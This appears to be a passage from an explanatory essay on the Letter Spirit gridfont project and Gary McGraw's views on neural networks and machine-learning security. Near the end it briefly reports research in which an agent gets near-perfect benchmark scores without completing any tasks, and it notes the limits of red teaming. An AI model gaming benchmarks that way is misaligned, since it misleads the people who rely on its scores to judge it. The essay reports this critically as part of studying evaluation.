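The program also struggled to invent a style without seeds. Only three of 20 such runs produced a fairly coherent style. In those three, the program happened to promote several similar letters with round parts early, and these guided the later letters. Rehling and Hofstadter later wrote that gridfonts designed from scratch are "usually stylistically coherent", which does not fit these results.

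### Objections to the founding claim

The project's founding claim was that creativity follows automatically from fluid concepts. The results are relevant to that claim only if the task is a fair test of it, and one objection is that the grid is a toy domain. Hofstadter and McGraw argued that the grid keeps the conceptual problem intact. They also pointed out that a novice can design a passable gridfont, but that designing a sophisticated one is very difficult.

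Rehling's results partly support them, because the program could read many styles that it could not continue. But the grid also takes some decisions away from the designer. Someone shortening a crossbar on paper can choose any length, while in Hofstadter and McGraw's example the grid allows only three options: removing the left quantum, the right quantum or both.

A second objection is that people supplied the program's knowledge of letters. Hofstadter and McGraw made the same complaint about DAFFODIL. In their own plan, the 26 letter categories would exist before a run, and the style would develop during it. This division is reasonable, since human designers also know the alphabet before they start. But Hofstadter and McGraw also wanted the letter concepts to be flexible, and Rehling acknowledged that the roles and abstract rules in the finished program were fixed. How a program might learn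 them remained an open question.

Rehling also had to defend a few thousand numerical settings, most of which had not come from experiments. Rehling said that small changes to many of them make almost no difference. For example, changing the weight for one possible width of a left post might alter a match by one point out of 210. Rehling calculated some of the other settings from large samples of letters. This answers the worry about fine-tuning, but the choice of roles mattered much more. McGraw and Rehling had settled on a set of roles in 1994 after each sketched a way to divide the alphabet. The set later proved inadequate for detecting style, and Rehling estimated that a correct choice would have saved six months of work in 1998.

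### Did creativity follow from fluid concepts?

Rehling called the program a "qualified success". Its main strength, measured against the six requirements, is the loop in which it judges its own drafts and gradually improves the alphabet. Its letter concepts are also linked through shared roles. But it only partly meets the requirement to judge and improve drafts, because it discards a bad draft and starts again without working out how to repair it.

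Rehling's program is weakest on flexible concepts and deep conceptual play, the two requirements closest to the founding claim. It has no Imaginer, and it lacks the network that let one concept slip into another in Copycat. In the planned example of the "t", the program would have resolved the conflict between letter and style by finding a related idea that satisfied both. For the "v" in Standard Square, Rehling's program instead reduced the weight of the style after each failure.

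Rehling's results therefore do not support the claim that creativity follows automatically from fluid concepts, but they do not refute it either, because he never built the most fluid parts of the design. The evidence is stronger for McGraw's argument about perception, since the finished alphabets were much better than the Drafter's unchecked work. A direct test of the founding claim would compare alphabets made by the same loop with fluid and with rigid letter concepts. Rehling's tests varied the seeds, the promotion rule, the randomness and the length of the run, but not the fluidity of the concepts.

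Rehling and Hofstadter also declined to compare the program's designs with people's quantitatively. They argued that the result would reflect the statistical method more than the model, and that such standards hinder research on creativity. Beauty is hard to measure, but researchers could have asked people only which letters belonged to the same style. This would have provided a check that did not depend on the program's scores or its authors' judgment. Rehling and Hofstadter made a more modest claim than the project's original one. They said that they had looked for mechanisms sufficient for "a semblance of creative behavior", and had not tried to reproduce most of the complexity of human creativity.

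## McGraw on neural networks, then and now

### The 1993 prediction

The networks that McGraw tested in 1993 recognised letters almost as well as the hand-built Dumrec, but he and Drasin expected networks to fail at design. They accepted that a network can judge a letter's category. Each of its 26 outputs can be more or less active, so it can rate a shape as a strong or weak "a", and an ambiguous shape can activate two outputs at once. But it has no similar way to rate style, and a good "a" may still not match the other letters of its gridfont.

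They considered training a second network on style and coordinating it with the first. But the finished gridfont that could serve as training data does not exist when design begins, and nobody could define style in terms of "key defining concepts". They concluded that a network would have to make analogies, which in their view no connectionist model had done. Until one did, they wrote, gridfont design would "remain out of reach to connectionism".

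As evidence, they cited a network that Grebert and colleagues described in *Network Generalization for Production* (1992). It was meant to produce the missing letters of a gridfont from a few examples, which is the whole Letter Spirit task. Grebert and colleagues found that it needed separate but connected groups of internal units for the letter and the font, a division much like Hofstadter's letter and spirit. Rehling later took his Hunt Four test from this work. McGraw and Drasin called the attempt unsuccessful but gave no figures, and one small network's failure was weak evidence about what all networks could do.

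### How the prediction fared

The point about training data turned out to be wrong, because a network can learn about style from other fonts. *Multi-Content GAN for Few-Shot Font Style Transfer* (Azadi, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on about 10,000 fonts. It could draw the rest of the capitals in a new style after seeing a few of them. Nobody had to define style, because the network had learned from the other fonts how the shape of one letter predicts the shape of another. FontDiffuser, a 2024 system, works from a single sample character.

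These systems do not clearly meet the project's standard of deep style. Stroke width, slant and serifs have counterparts in most letters, so a network can learn from examples how to carry them over. It is harder to extend a style from a seed letter that breaks a norm in an unfamiliar way, such as one with a raised crossbar that has to become a raised arch in the "h". Researchers usually score font generators by how closely the new letters match the real font and by which results people prefer. A system can do well on both measures without being able to handle such seeds. Rehling's program did not fully meet the standard either.

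Language models have made more direct progress on analogy. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem, including letter-string puzzles like Copycat's. It matched or beat university students on most of them. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then rearranged the alphabet in the letter-string puzzles. People still did well but GPT models did much worse, which suggested that the models relied on familiar sequences. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2025 that the new puzzles also required careful counting, and that GPT-4 could solve them when allowed to write and run code. All these models are now several generations old, so their failures are poor evidence about current ones.

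Font generators therefore appeared before there was good evidence that networks could make analogies. If McGraw and Drasin meant that drawing a matching alphabet from a few samples requires analogy, they were wrong. They may instead have meant that carrying a new idea between letters with different parts requires it, and font generators don't show whether that is true. A direct test would be to give a current model a few letters from an unusual gridfont, such as Shorts, have it draw the rest, and ask people whether the new letters belong with the originals.

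### What and how

McGraw returned to neural networks after more than two decades in software security. In January 2019, he retired from the software company Synopsys and co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group in Virginia. In a local college's January 2020 announcement (Laurel Ridge, 2020), he recalled wondering whether the field had made "any real progress" and finding mostly faster computers and larger data sets. At about the same time, he told the engineering association IEEE that the advances were "not breakthroughs in terms of cognitive science". These remarks understate the changes in network design, which include the 2017 introduction of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

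His main idea in this period is a distinction between "how" and "what", which he explained to the security news site Decipher in early 2024. A programmer who knows how to do a task writes the instructions, while one who doesn't can train a machine on a large pile of examples of what the answer should be. The machine then does the task, but "we still don't know how". An article in Lawfare makes the same distinction and describes the trained machine as having, in some sense, become the "what". *No Security Meter for AI*, published by McGraw's Berryville Institute of Machine Learning in May 2026, still uses the idea when it advises developers to clean up their "WHAT piles", meaning their training data.

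The 1993 programs illustrate the difference, although McGraw does not use them as an example. People chose Dumrec's features and weights, whereas Netrec received only shapes and the correct letters. McGraw and Drasin could not fully explain how Netrec used this information. None of their largest networks learned the training letters at any learning rate, and McGraw and Drasin wrote that they were "not sure why".

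The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because engineers know how they train a network and how it calculates, even though they often cannot explain why it produces a particular answer. McGraw acknowledged this himself in a 2024 interview with Rik Farrow for the computing association USENIX, saying "We know the theory, we know the code".

In the same interview, McGraw described language models as word predictors with "no possibility of thought or concepts". This is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody knows how they work. If researchers cannot tell what a network's internal states represent, they cannot rule out that some of those states work like concepts. The analogy results also count against such a firm denial, although they do not show that the models have fluid concepts in Hofstadter's sense.

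### From "not a black box" to black boxes

McGraw already thought in 2019 that trained machine-learning systems were hard to explain, even when anyone could read their code, though he seemed to reverse his position on black boxes between then and 2024. In a June 2019 interview in The Parallax, *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)*, he said that "we don't always know why or how machines do the things we ask". He also said that people often treat machine-learning algorithms as a black box, "but they're not a black box. They're software." He was discussing tools such as TensorFlow, Google's openly published machine-learning software.

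By January 2024 McGraw was discussing large language models, which most customers buy or rent already trained. His institute's 2020 analysis had divided a machine-learning system into nine components, and he told Decipher that with language models, four of them were now hidden in a black box. The vendor chooses the training data, divides it up and decides when training is finished. Customers have to accept the vendor's decisions about risk, and McGraw told Duo that vendors "don't tell you how they did that".

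Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024) lists 81 risks, 23 of which arise inside the black-box model. McGraw told Farrow that regulators should require something like the ingredients list on a can of food for LLMs. He returned to the issue in June 2026 on his own Silver Bullet Security Podcast, saying that most organisations rent AI through an interface that hides important parts of the model.

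A vendor could end this secrecy by publishing its decisions, but that would not explain how the network works. McGraw told TechTarget in 2024 that the risks exist in open-source models as well as closed ones. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, but not the training data.

Some of the network's workings may be easier to recover than McGraw's account suggests. Willison (2026) reports a study by Takehi and colleagues that found that frontier models, especially GPT-6 Astra, can interpret and modify the raw weights of a machine-learning model. Willison then got an open model running on a laptop to do the same with one of the study's examples. The models received the weights as text, so this is strong evidence for networks small enough to write out, but how well the method would work on a network the size of a commercial language model remains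 unknown.

### Lost tails and flat fiction

The institute's 2024 analysis ranked "recursive pollution" as the top risk. Language models make mistakes, people publish the output, and developers collect it from the web to train new models. McGraw compared this to the feedback when a guitarist stands too close to an amplifier. He told Decipher that this training cuts off the tails of a bell curve. The common cases in the middle grow, while the rare ones that experts argue about disappear.

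A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one case in 1,000 is of some rare kind, and a model produces 1,000 examples in the right proportions to train its successor. The chance that none of them is of the rare kind is

(1 − 1/1000)^1000 ≈ 0.37.

A successor that learns only the frequencies in those examples will then never produce the rare kind, and neither will any later model trained only on its output. With 10,000 examples, the chance of losing the rare kind in one generation falls to about 1 in 22,000. Real language models seldom give anything a probability of exactly zero, but rare cases can still become steadily rarer.

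McGraw cited research by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found in 2024 that "indiscriminate" training on model output causes irreversible defects, including the loss of the tails of the original data distribution. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), AI wrote most or all of the text in 49.9% of new web articles in the first quarter of 2026, almost the same share as a year earlier. In April 2026, Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* reported on a paper in which Hector Zenil argues that models cannot keep improving by training on their own output.

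However, developers do not have to train indiscriminately. Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* noted that keeping original human text could prevent collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the human data. Models have also become much more capable as AI text has spread across the web. This is evidence against a general collapse, though a model can improve overall and still lose some rare cases. McGraw's warning is therefore sound for careless training, but he was wrong to describe the loss as happening whenever a model learns.

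Rehling's program had a small version of the same problem in tests, when it promoted its own letters to seeds too easily. Rehling ran those tests after McGraw had left the project, and McGraw does not mention them when he discusses pollution.

McGraw used the bell curve to explain machine writing too. He told Decipher's Dennis Fisher that a model built to write Fisher's kind of novel would do "a terrible job", producing something flat, with no sparkle and no intrigue among the characters. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested a similar claim on short passages in the styles of well-known authors. Readers with training in creative writing strongly preferred human imitations to those of models given only instructions and examples. But when the researchers trained a model further on a single author's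 books, such readers preferred the model's passages for both style and quality.

This is good evidence against McGraw's prediction about imitating a particular writer, at least over a few hundred words. It does not test his point about intrigue among the characters, which needs a much longer text to develop. In *Model Collapse*, Boutet de Monvel (2026) also questions whether collapse is always a loss in art, and compares it with early video artists' experiments with feedback. McGraw's own comparison allows for that possibility, since he noted that rock guitarists love feedback.

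### Representation, self-judgment and error

In both his early and later work, McGraw has been interested in what a system represents internally. In the 1990s he built the role model, a system whose representations people could read. In 2024 he told Farrow that the field needed "a science of representation", including an account of how widely a network should spread information across its units. He called this "a cognitive science issue" on his podcast in June 2026. Letter Spirit needed readable representations so that other parts of the program could use them, but the institute now wants them so that engineers can find risks.

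McGraw's dissertation work also treated judging one's own output as part of creativity. His later remarks on the subject are mostly about reliability. He told Farrow that nobody tells a language model what is right or wrong in its first stage of training, so the later stages need a person or some other "oracle". On the podcast in May 2026, he said that a model can predict the next token but "doesn't really have a hunch" and lacks a person's sense that a design feels wrong (Silver Bullet Security Podcast).

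Current systems can still revise their work without a hunch. In April 2026 the security researcher Giovanni Vigna told McGraw on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast about a system in which one AI agent writes a software patch, another tries to break it, and the first writes a better one. This is close to the loop of drafting and judging that Letter Spirit's designers wanted. This approach works well for software because a failed patch is much easier to detect than a letter in the wrong style.

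The two periods differ most in how McGraw uses errors. In the 1990s he compared programs' mistakes with people's to find out whether programs and people recognised letters in a similar way. In 2019 his example was a stop sign with tape on it, which a vehicle's vision system read as a 45 mph speed limit. This error matters because an attacker could exploit it, and it matters much less whether people would make the same mistake. He also objects to calling a language model's errors "hallucinations", because the word makes a wrong answer sound like a human experience.

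In both periods he has distrusted scores as a guide to what a system does. The role model and Netrec+ had similar scores but made different mistakes. *No Security Meter for AI* cites UC Berkeley research showing that an agent could get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks without completing any tasks.

### How much came from the early work?

McGraw connects his current work with his time as a student. He told IEEE that he read *The Mind's I*, a book Hofstadter co-edited, while studying philosophy at Virginia. He reorganised a philosophy of mind course around it, invited Hofstadter to lecture and then decided to do a doctorate with him. He told Farrow that his first publication, in 1989, was on a recurrent neural network, in which signals can loop back. In May 2026 he described AI agents that build their own tools as "Hofstadterian", after the strange loops in Hofstadter's books.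 On the *Science* page of his website, McGraw says that the institute's research is based on "a working theory of distributed representation", a central idea of connectionism.

McGraw does not say that Letter Spirit gave him the distinction between what and how, or his views on self-judgment and error. Those links are inferred from similarities between his early and later work, and software security explains many of the same views. In 2019 he told The Parallax that 20 years of lessons from software security applied to machine learning, and that the field reminded him of software in the early 1990s. The institute's method of going through a system's design part by part and listing the risks comes from software security. So does his objection to relying on "red teams", who attack a model to see whether it is safe. Security engineers had already learned that a failed attack does not prove a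 system secure. "Black box" is also a standard term in security testing, where it means testing a program without seeing its code.

McGraw's work in security explains his demands on vendors better than Letter Spirit does. He told Farrow that he knew almost nothing about security when he joined Cigital in 1995, so these methods cannot have come from his doctorate. His student years better explain his interest in representation and concepts, which a security engineer could largely ignore. But many critics who never studied with Hofstadter also doubt that language models have concepts, so McGraw's doubt alone is weak evidence of Hofstadter's influence.

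Hofstadter's change of mind is further evidence that the early work did not determine McGraw's later view. In 2014 he told Google engineers that he was "terrified" by the progress of AI, though he still doubted many of the boldest forecasts. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, and that he would never have thought deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. That July he told the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks that AI was now constantly finding the essence of situations, which it could not do reliably two years earlier. In his theory, people do this mostly by analogy. Less than a year later McGraw, who had learned that theory from him, told interviewers that language models have no concepts at all.
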